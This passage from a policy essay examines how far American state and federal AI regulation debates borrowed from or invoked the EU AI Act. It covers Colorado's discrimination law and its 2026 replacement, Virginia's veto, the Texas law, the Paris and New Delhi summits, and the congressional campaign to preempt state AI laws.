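Ball's examples are less convincing. He cited a count of only eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, but Colorado's law did not deal with the police. He also described a hospital system that recommended less care for black patients because hospitals had spent less on them, but an impact assessment is meant to find that kind of fault before it does harm.

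### The sponsors' reply

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate and the law's main sponsor, said in an online discussion that Miller reported, "The EU is doing it, so we can do it." Legislators in the working group saw the resemblance as a reason to support the bill, because they wanted their laws to be compatible with the EU's so that a company could satisfy both with much the same work.

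Rodriguez gave the Senate a different reason. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes him as saying that the bill had started out much broader and that "high-risk discrimination" was at its core. Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun that such discrimination was already happening in background checks, CV screening and car insurance.

The best answer to Ball's point about existing law is that people can't easily use that law if they don't know how a machine judged them. A statement in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) made this argument, saying that someone refused a job or a home deserved "to know what criteria went into that decision". This supports notices and appeals more than yearly impact assessments, and Colorado eventually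 dropped the assessments and kept the notices and appeals.

### Colorado signs, delays and replaces its law

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his letter to legislators, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and worried about the law's effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements". He also warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition, but did not mention Europe. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

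By January 2025, a Colorado task force had found agreement only on minor changes to the state's AI law, and the term "substantial factor" was among the points still in dispute. That August, the legislature delayed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Manatt's *CO Enacts "High-Risk" AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI anti-discrimination law in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers build "the state's preferred views" into their systems. The Justice Department then moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while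 exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Neither argument depends on where the law came from. The Justice Department's main target, liability for unequal results without intent to discriminate, is an American doctrine that the Supreme Court recognised in a 1971 employment case. Ball had noticed this too, and described the bills as EU policy with "American center-left quirks".

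Colorado's legislature replaced the law before a court could settle the matter. According to Colorado House Democrats, a task force convened by Polis had spent six months on a new framework. Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The 2024 law had passed the House 41 to 22.

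The new law drops the high-risk category, the duty of care and impact assessments. Developers must still document their systems. Deployers must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about them and, if the result is unfavourable, explain its role within 30 days. Those people can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps one element of the AI Act, an exemption for certain "narrow procedural tasks".

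Groups that had opposed each other over the first law supported the second. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) summarises a Senate hearing on 5 May at which the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favour. Consumer Reports and the state's Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

Colorado therefore gave up most of what it had taken from Europe, but its officials blamed the law's cost and complexity. The EU was having similar trouble, and its negotiators agreed in the same month to postpone its rules for high-risk AI.

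The argument over details has continued. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the attorney general's draft rules went beyond the law and lacked a cost estimate. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI's case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended, although the new duties had not yet begun. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the replacement law is narrower than the original but has no exemption for small organisations.

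### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094, sponsored by Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, reached Governor Glenn Youngkin in early 2025. It kept the high-risk category, the duty of care and the impact assessments. But the version that passed was narrower than Colorado's law because it applied only where the system's output was the principal basis for a decision. It left enforcement to the attorney general, although Ball had warned that Virginians would be able to sue companies themselves.

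Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He called it a "rigid framework" that would put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups", and predicted that Virginia would lose jobs and investment because of it. He said existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and data use.

The veto statement does not mention Europe. Ball had made several of the same points a month earlier, so his essay, or others like it, may have reached the governor's office. But a Republican governor who had campaigned on attracting business could easily have come up with these objections without the AI Act, and Polis, a Democrat, had raised some of them in 2024.

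### Texas narrows its bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version of the Texas bill, HB 1709, in December 2024. It resembled the EU AI Act more closely than the Colorado and Virginia bills did, combining Colorado's duties for high-risk systems with a list of banned uses. Ball observed that the list borrowed heavily from the AI Act's.

In March 2025 Capriglione filed a much shorter replacement, HB 149, which dropped the high-risk category and the impact assessments for private companies. The new bill consisted mostly of bans on building or using AI for particular harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A company breaks the discrimination rule only if it intends to discriminate, and under the law a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. The law also created a programme in which companies can test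 products under relaxed rules. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

One of the legislature's stated purposes is to "facilitate and advance the responsible development and use" of AI. The law does not mention the EU. Ball's essay came out a month before the replacement, so the comparison may have embarrassed a Republican sponsor. The timing is equally consistent with ordinary lobbying by Texan businesses, which had their own reasons to oppose impact assessments.

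The law kept one European provision, a ban on government bodies using AI for social scoring. Its definition of social scoring closely follows the AI Act's, including the reference to "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment. A Republican legislature and governor were evidently willing to enact European wording when they liked the rule and it didn't burden business.

### Discrimination bills and safety proposals

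None of these bills was a safety proposal, since they set no threshold for computing power and required no tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or escape human control. Colorado's 2024 law could have covered a small lender using simple credit-scoring software. But the developer of the world's most powerful model would mainly have had to make sure that consumers knew they were dealing with an AI, unless someone offered the model for making decisions about people.

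People often discussed the two kinds of bill as if they were one. De Graaf, for instance, counted both SB 1047 and California's discrimination bill when estimating the state's overlap with the AI Act. Headlines about "the EU AI Act" coming to America also made the difference less clear.

Ball himself distinguished between them. When a reader asked whether there was any alternative to copying the AI Act, he suggested a national standard based on responsible scaling policies, in which AI developers set out what dangers they will test for and what safeguards they will add as their models improve. He said the standard could even become global, because the EU's Code of Practice was "essentially a beefed up version" of the same requirement.

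## The 2025 Paris summit

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, while Virginia's legislators were still working on their bill. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had begun in November 2023 with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day JD Vance, the new American vice president, criticised European technology law and played down AI safety in his first speech abroad.

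### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Safety had become a lower priority before Vance spoke. *France's AI Action Summit*, written by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares the Paris summit with Britain's earlier one. Britain limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries and concentrated on safety. France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and focused mainly on investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment in French AI and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

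People who worked on severe risks mostly met at side events. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had just published the first International AI Safety Report with over a hundred contributors, spoke at many of them. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, AI companies had promised to write safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Many had done so by the Paris summit, but CSIS found that none presented its framework there and that the companies showed off new products instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

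Britain had already left the EU when it made safety the priority of these summits, and it was France, an EU member, that moved them away from it. This fits poorly with the idea that AI safety is a European cause.

### What Vance said about European law

JD Vance made four main points in his speech, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should make workers more productive without replacing them.

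Vance named two European laws. He said the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". The law requires platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to assess wider risks, which can include disinformation. He also said the GDPR burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs, so that some simply blocked European users. Some firms did block European users when the GDPR took effect in 2018, including several large American newspapers.

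Vance did not mention the AI Act, whose first bans had started to apply nine days earlier. Some press reports made his target sound more specific than it was. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that he had railed against "excessive regulation" of AI by the EU, but in the transcript that phrase refers to regulation of AI in general. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, said he warned Europe against "overly precautionary" rules. He used those words to describe what the American government's own AI plan would avoid, then invited other countries to follow that plan if it suited them.

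Vance's two complaints about regulation need different answers. One was that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said the United States "cannot and will not accept". He cited the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. This complaint concerns trade and sovereignty, and it had a factual basis, since both laws bind American companies that serve European users.

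The other complaint was that regulating AI too early would stop people taking the risks that progress requires. Vance addressed this to every government in the room, including his own, although he asked "our European friends, in particular" to be more optimistic. He said he still wanted international regulation, but of a kind that fostered the technology. He gave no example of an AI rule that had done damage. As evidence, he said he expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028 and that over half would probably go to the United States, which he credited to its "open regulatory environment". The forecast doesn't show how much of that share would be due to light regulation, and how much to the country having most of the largest technology companies and a great deal of capital.

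### Safety against opportunity

Vance opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he described as the theme of a summit "a couple of years ago". Halfway through, he complained that some of America's friends were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids, then said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

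He contrasted both AI safety and European regulation with opportunity, so a listener could easily conclude that they were much the same thing, though he never called AI safety a European idea. The laws he cited, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, give little support for this conclusion, because neither is about testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He left out the AI Act's short chapter on the most capable models, which is the part of European law that deals with such risks.

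Vance also argued against safety rules on grounds unrelated to Europe. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already dominated the market, and that governments should ask whom such rules would benefit. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the safety law that California proposed in 2024.

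Vance was also less dismissive of danger than he sounded in his opening. He promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse" and to keep hostile governments from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". One of the first duties in SB 1047 was to secure models against theft. Near the end he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He added that concerns about safety did not "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

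### How American groups used the speech

The R Street Institute, whose staff had attacked SB 1047 as European, published a response on the day of the speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation, which it described as risk-averse and as limiting free expression. Vance had not mentioned the AI Act, but the article listed "a complicated new AI act" among the layers of European law that it blamed for discouraging investment. It described the earlier summits as gatherings where "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI. The article thus presented the AI Act and the Bletchley Park summit as parts of the same mistake, although Britain had held the summit before the Act became law and had no part in writing the Act.

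Three weeks later the US Chamber of Commerce applied the speech to state laws, which Vance had not mentioned. Writing for the Chamber, Richards (2025) praised Vance for a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue. He warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were moving toward "EU-style AI regulation", and asked Congress for a single national strategy. Colorado's law and Virginia's bill, which was then awaiting Governor Youngkin's decision, dealt with discrimination rather than safety.

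### Europe changes course

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, who did not stay to listen. Most of *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) was about money and computing power. She rejected the claim that Europe had already lost the AI race and announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission's initiative would add the other €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

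Von der Leyen defended the AI Act in only a few sentences. She said that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe, and that the Act gave 450 million people one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She added that safety was "in the interest of business", then promised to cut red tape. Her case for a single set of rules was very close to what the Chamber of Commerce wanted from Congress, except that the Chamber hoped a national approach would be lighter.

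Macron also defended regulation while promising to reduce it. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." The German broadcaster DW noted that he too called for cutting red tape. In his speech on the first day, he described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS pointed out that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which the EU had treated as the basis of its approach since 2020.

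Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, thought Brussels appeared to be aligning with Washington. GZERO Media suggested that American criticism might be having an effect, and cited the Commission's withdrawal of its planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Vance's speech can't explain the withdrawal, because the Commission adopted the work programme containing it on the same day, 11 February. Earlier pressure from American companies and officials may have contributed, as may European worries about growth, which Macron and von der Leyen were already voicing. The amendments that later delayed much of the AI Act came from the same push for simplification as the withdrawal.

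### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI was short and non-binding. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories wanted AI to be accessible, "safe, secure and trustworthy" and environmentally sustainable. They also announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest and observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and energy. The EU's work appears once, in a list of existing initiatives alongside those of the UN, the OECD and the G7. The AI Act does not appear in the declaration, and signing it would not have extended European law to anyone.

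The Law Gazette reported that the United States "declined to set out its reasons" for refusing, so any account of its motives rests on the speech and on unofficial reports. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections match the administration's general politics and have little to do with how strictly Europe regulates AI.

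A government spokesperson explained Britain's decision not to sign, telling the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer five months later, and noted that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. On this account, the declaration said too little about danger, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. The Future of Life Institute had also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

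Some doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal and hoped it would preserve the chance to work closely with the United States. Downing Street denied following Washington's lead, but it had a motive to stay close to the Americans because President Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium and Britain was trying to avoid a quarrel. It is therefore plausible that Britain was following the United States, but no public evidence shows that the tariffs decided the matter.

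Later accounts have blurred the difference between the two refusals. CEPA, the Washington think tank that had published Kovacevich's early warning about the AI Act, wrote that both countries had argued that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security. But the United States had given no official argument, and Britain had come closest to the point about innovation when it spoke of balancing "opportunity and security". CEPA also took the refusals to show "the limits of a more prescriptive approach", although the declaration prescribed almost nothing.

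### New Delhi, and the American position since

The next summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. A month earlier, he had told NBC News that "overburdening regulations, like the EU AI Act" were "an absolute disaster". As evidence, he claimed that decades of experience amounted to an "A-B test" of how to lead in technology, meaning a side-by-side trial of two versions. But an A-B test assigns its subjects at random, and the United States and Europe differ in far more than their regulations.

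Kratsios was more diplomatic in New Delhi, and *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) does not name the EU or the AI Act. He recalled that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He warned countries against giving up their capacity to innovate for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats", a phrase many listeners would have connected with Brussels. He also argued that policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

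Kratsios was partly trying to sell American AI. In the same speech he promoted a government programme for exporting it and announced new financing to help developing countries buy it. Governments that were still deciding whether to regulate AI were also potential customers for American chips and models, so the United States had a commercial reason to steer them away from Europe's example. Warnings about the AI Act seem to have been common at the summit. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) complained that people were presenting the Act "quite expertly as a cautionary tale".

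Yet he recommended regulating AI by use and by sector, and said that frameworks to safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust, which was also von der Leyen's case for the AI Act. The United States and some 90 other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings (2026) took the US endorsement as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance.

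In the months after the New Delhi summit, some American officials began to take the dangers more seriously. In 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described Vance's speech as typical of the view, "then common" in the administration, that people greatly overstated the risks of AI. By September 2026 the government had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. Under it, officials could get access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model.

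American officials nevertheless continued to contrast their approach with Europe's. At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina that month, they urged other countries to avoid the EU's approach, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Elon Musk told the meeting that new things in Europe were "generally default illegal". That is wrong about the AI Act, which places almost no obligations on most AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, replied that the difference was not "so like black and white", because American court cases and state laws often dealt with the same concerns. She was right about the concerns, but the US and the EU still address them quite differently. The American reviews are voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish the framework, while the AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models and allows the Commission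 to fine them.

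## The American campaign to override state AI laws

Three months after Vance's speech in Paris, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump pursued the same aim with an executive order that December, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a compromise.

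Preemption is the overriding of state laws by federal law. Supporters of preempting state AI laws often said it would keep European regulation out of the United States, though they relied at least as much on arguments about competition with China and the needs of startups.

### The argument for preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state lines, so they are interstate commerce, which the Constitution allows Congress to regulate. They say that if the states legislate separately, companies will face conflicting rules. Since nobody will train a separate model for each state, they argue, the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for the whole country. If that state had borrowed from the EU, Americans would live under European regulation that Congress never voted for.

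Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, made an argument about interstate commerce at a September 2025 hearing, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). He argued that states could regulate how people within their borders use AI, but that training frontier models was a matter for Congress because it affects national security and the whole economy. He had to address a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even when the farms were in other states. Farmers can build new pens to satisfy California, Frazier said, but training a second frontier model would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

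That is a good reason for Congress to regulate frontier models itself, but a weaker one for stopping the states before it has done so. Frazier's own example of the stakes was that AI had made it easier for bad actors to create biological weapons, the danger that safety proposals address.

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and this was the usual evidence for a patchwork. But most bills never become law, and many of these had little to do with how companies build models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a House hearing that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026).

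Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, objected to the complaint that state laws create a patchwork. "Federalism is a patchwork," he told the September hearing. States had laws on child labour, minimum wages and pollution before Congress did, and he thought it would have made no sense to abolish those laws before writing federal ones.

The complaint about a patchwork is also in tension with the complaint about California. If companies build every model to the strictest state's standard, they mostly have one standard to meet. They have to meet fifty only if the states' rules conflict or each state requires its own paperwork. Both can happen, but the number of bills doesn't show how often they do.

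### Europe had a patchwork too

The last step holds only if the state laws are European in content. That was partly true of the discrimination bills in Colorado and Virginia, and hardly true of SB 1047. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the EU had already done to its member states much of what the campaigners wanted Congress to do to the American states.

The AI Act was meant to replace differing national rules with a single set. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce held this up as an example to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but said in the same answer that the United States should not be like Europe.

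The two views are compatible, since a single law can be light or strict. But then Europe's example supports uniform rules and is evidence only against strict ones. The moratorium also went further than the EU in one respect, because it would have suspended state rules before Congress had agreed on any replacement, whereas the EU replaced national rules with a common set of duties.

American executives sometimes complained about European fragmentation as well. Michael Intrator, the head of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, told senators in May 2025 that he worried about "each component of their union having its own set of rules". Heather likewise criticised national authorities for enforcing the GDPR unevenly. On this evidence, fifty state AI laws would give America the kind of fragmentation that the AI Act was supposed to end in Europe.

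Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, drew a different lesson from European privacy law at the same Senate hearing. He said that Congress had never passed a national privacy law while Europe had passed two, and that most American companies of any size now follow the European rules across the United States because "it's just more efficient". He concluded that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". If he was right, blocking state laws without passing a federal one could leave American developers more exposed to the Brussels effect, because the AI Act would still apply to whatever they sold in Europe.

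### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Senator Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had framed the hearing as a choice between America and Europe before it began. He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He invited Smith, Intrator, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD.

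In his opening statement, Cruz asked whether the United States would embrace its history of "entrepreneurial freedom" or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He supported the contrast with figures on economic growth and startup funding. His model was the 1990s, when Congress regulated the internet lightly and put a moratorium on taxing access to it.

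He applied the European label broadly. He said that the Biden administration had tried to align its policy with the EU, and that Biden's executive order had inspired the states to do the same. He also attacked testing for discrimination and government guidance on best practices, which he called "something out of Orwell". Later he said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and that European standards had killed the continent's technology industry. On this view, even voluntary advice from a federal agency could lead towards European-style regulation.

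Cruz then said that state legislatures were "mimicking the EU". His example was SB 1047, which he called "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration" (the DMV is the state office that issues driving licences), though the bill would not have required a licence. He said opponents had "overwhelmingly defeated" it, but both houses had passed it by wide margins before Governor Newsom vetoed it. His main question to the witnesses was how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

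The table shows the four answers alongside the witnesses' replies to two other questions. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. At the end, Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation or some other form of preemption.

| Witness | "Prior approval" on the EU's model | Standards from NIST | A "learning period" or preemption |
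| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | "I think that would be disastrous" | "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" | Unsure what the period meant, but one light federal approach "sounds great to me" |
| Su, AMD | "I agree with the comments that Sam made" | Yes | Would appreciate a federal approach "with really thoughtful regulation" |
| Smith, Microsoft | "I agree"; pre-approval, "including at state levels", would "really slow innovation" | Yes | Supported giving the federal government the ability to lead, including on "pre-release reviews" |
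| Intrator, CoreWeave | "A patchwork of regulatory overlays will cause friction" | Yes | "I agree with both of my colleagues" |

Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quotes Cruz that afternoon saying all four witnesses had "agreed it would be disastrous" to adopt a heavy-handed approach like the EU's. Only Altman had used the word "disastrous". Su and Smith agreed with him, but Intrator had answered a question about a regulatory patchwork, which is a different problem from prior approval.

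Cruz's retelling also dropped the phrase "prior approval", on which the original question depended. The AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models, and providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the sensitive uses on its high-risk list. The executives had therefore rejected a system much stricter than the one Europe applies to their main products.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, responded that he didn't think anybody, even on his side of the committee, was proposing approval of that kind, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman replied, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic shift in tone since Altman's appeal for regulation two years earlier, towards "scant, if any, regulation".

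Altman also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that "a risk-based approach to regulation" made a lot of sense to him. The AI Act is built on that principle, although neither of them mentioned the connection.

Only one senator, the Missouri Republican Eric Schmitt, asked what exactly had gone wrong in Europe. Altman told him that OpenAI often had to launch new features everywhere except the EU and a few other places, because those places had "this long process before a model can go out". But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August, so privacy or competition law more likely caused the delays.

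Much of the hearing was about electricity, building permits, chip exports and skilled immigration rather than Europe, and nearly everyone talked about China. Altman thought American models were the best in the world, but not by "a huge amount of time". Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, asking about a patchwork of state laws, accused the EU of regulating first and asking questions later, and warned that the lead over China had shrunk to about six months. Altman answered that complying with fifty sets of rules would be "quite bad", and nobody on the panel disagreed. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that Cruz had described the future of American AI mostly by what it should not include, and that preemption remained one of his top priorities.

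### The ten-year moratorium

The following week, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws aimed at AI models and automated decision systems. Among other exceptions, it exempted laws that applied equally to other technology. The committee held its own hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a day before the House passed the bill by one vote.

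Speakers discussed Europe more at this hearing, and now named the AI Act directly. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, standing in for the committee's chairman, called it "a stark example of regulation going too far", then turned immediately to the "similar challenges" of state laws. Heather said bills in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed Europe's approach. But when a congressman asked whether the United States risked a culture in which inventors need permission, Heather replied, "I don't know that we are at risk of doing that here yet," although he thought the states were heading that way.

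Kak said the idea that Colorado's law continued the EU model was "not grounded in fact", because the law mainly required disclosures and impact assessments. She was right that the law demanded less than the AI Act, but wrong about its origins, since its drafters had borrowed some of the Act's structure and wording.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, defended the moratorium in detail but rarely cited Europe. He argued that large companies could cope with a thousand state laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. He wanted to act before Congress had written a replacement because of what had happened with privacy, where states had passed their own laws while Congress hesitated and had then become the chief opponents of a federal law that would override them. He argued that a moratorium would prevent a repeat. He said he would love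 it to last "months, not years", and that the ten-year period was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

His reading of the privacy fight is plausible, but the same history also supports his opponents' case. Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law despite pressure from state laws. Without those laws, technology companies that disliked regulation would have had less reason to bargain. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but she called the ban a giveaway to the technology industry and said it would give Congress another reason to delay. She added that European laws were imperfect, "but at least they had the guts to do something".

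The most politically forceful replies concerned children. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, described the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. She also said that 40 state attorneys general had written to defend laws against AI-generated explicit material and other abuses. The hearing record also contains opposing letters from the National Conference of State Legislatures; Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology; and Encode, a youth-led AI safety group. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician, told Republicans that they should pass national protections before dealing with preemption.

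Obernolte answered that states could keep using their ordinary consumer protection laws against AI companies. This exception mattered, but the proposal would still have blocked laws written specifically for chatbots, and companies could have spent years arguing in court over which laws counted as general. Kak added that suing after a death cannot undo it.

People worried about severe risks also objected that ten years is an extremely long time in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in *The New York Times* that June. He called the moratorium too blunt and proposed a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for dangers. He also wanted a national standard, so he was objecting to blocking state laws before one existed.

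In the Senate, budget rules limited what such a bill could contain, so Cruz recast the moratorium as a condition on some federal broadband money. On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders asking them to drop the moratorium. They praised the rest of the bill but called this provision "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned", as Raskin later quoted them. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for musicians' voices and likenesses, then abandoned it when critics said the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium.

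The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium could not survive, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But the result does show that the warning about Europe was not enough to keep Republicans united. Many of the governors and senators who rejected the moratorium did not favor European regulation. They wanted to protect children, local industries and their states' powers, and the comparison with Brussels did not address any of these concerns.

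### From Brussels to Sacramento

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with principles for federal legislation and a bill called the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hindered them. His speech introducing them, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, does not name Europe, though it promises to counter foreign governments that try to censor Americans. It instead warns of a world order "built on surveillance and coercion" if China wins.

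Cruz may have had good reason to leave Europe out. The AI Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision. His version is more generous to companies because it waives rules outright, but the EU had already adopted the basic idea.

The House Judiciary subcommittee that heard Frazier a week later gave more attention to California, and titled its hearing "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The chairman, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that Americans were the innovators, the Chinese "the duplicators" and the Europeans "the regulators", and that his home state was now rivalling the EU. He put Vance's Paris speech into the record. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had testified in May, warned again of states importing "European style technocratic regulatory policies".

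Thierer wanted Congress to start by preempting state laws on frontier models. He argued that the costs of these laws would spread across the country and that state officials lacked the technical expertise and national security information to write them well. Those are serious points, but the argument about startups barely applies to frontier models, since so few companies can train them.

Some supporters of preemption were quite friendly to the safety rules themselves and did not treat them as European ideas. Kevin Kiley, another Californian Republican, thought it fantastical that California's legislature should regulate the most powerful technology in history. But he found "some decent ideas" in the state's latest bill, SB 53, including requirements to report incidents and publish safety protocols, and he wanted the federal government to fund more safety research. Frazier called SB 53 "the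 least bad option" he had seen and praised its protection for whistleblowers.

Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, told the hearing that the EU's approach was "incorrect" and that trying to micromanage AI systems was doomed to failure. But she also thought it wrong to override state laws with nothing ready to replace them. Issa said he completely agreed that preemption without a solution "would not be well received". Both members disliked European regulation, but they agreed that this did not settle what should happen to the states.

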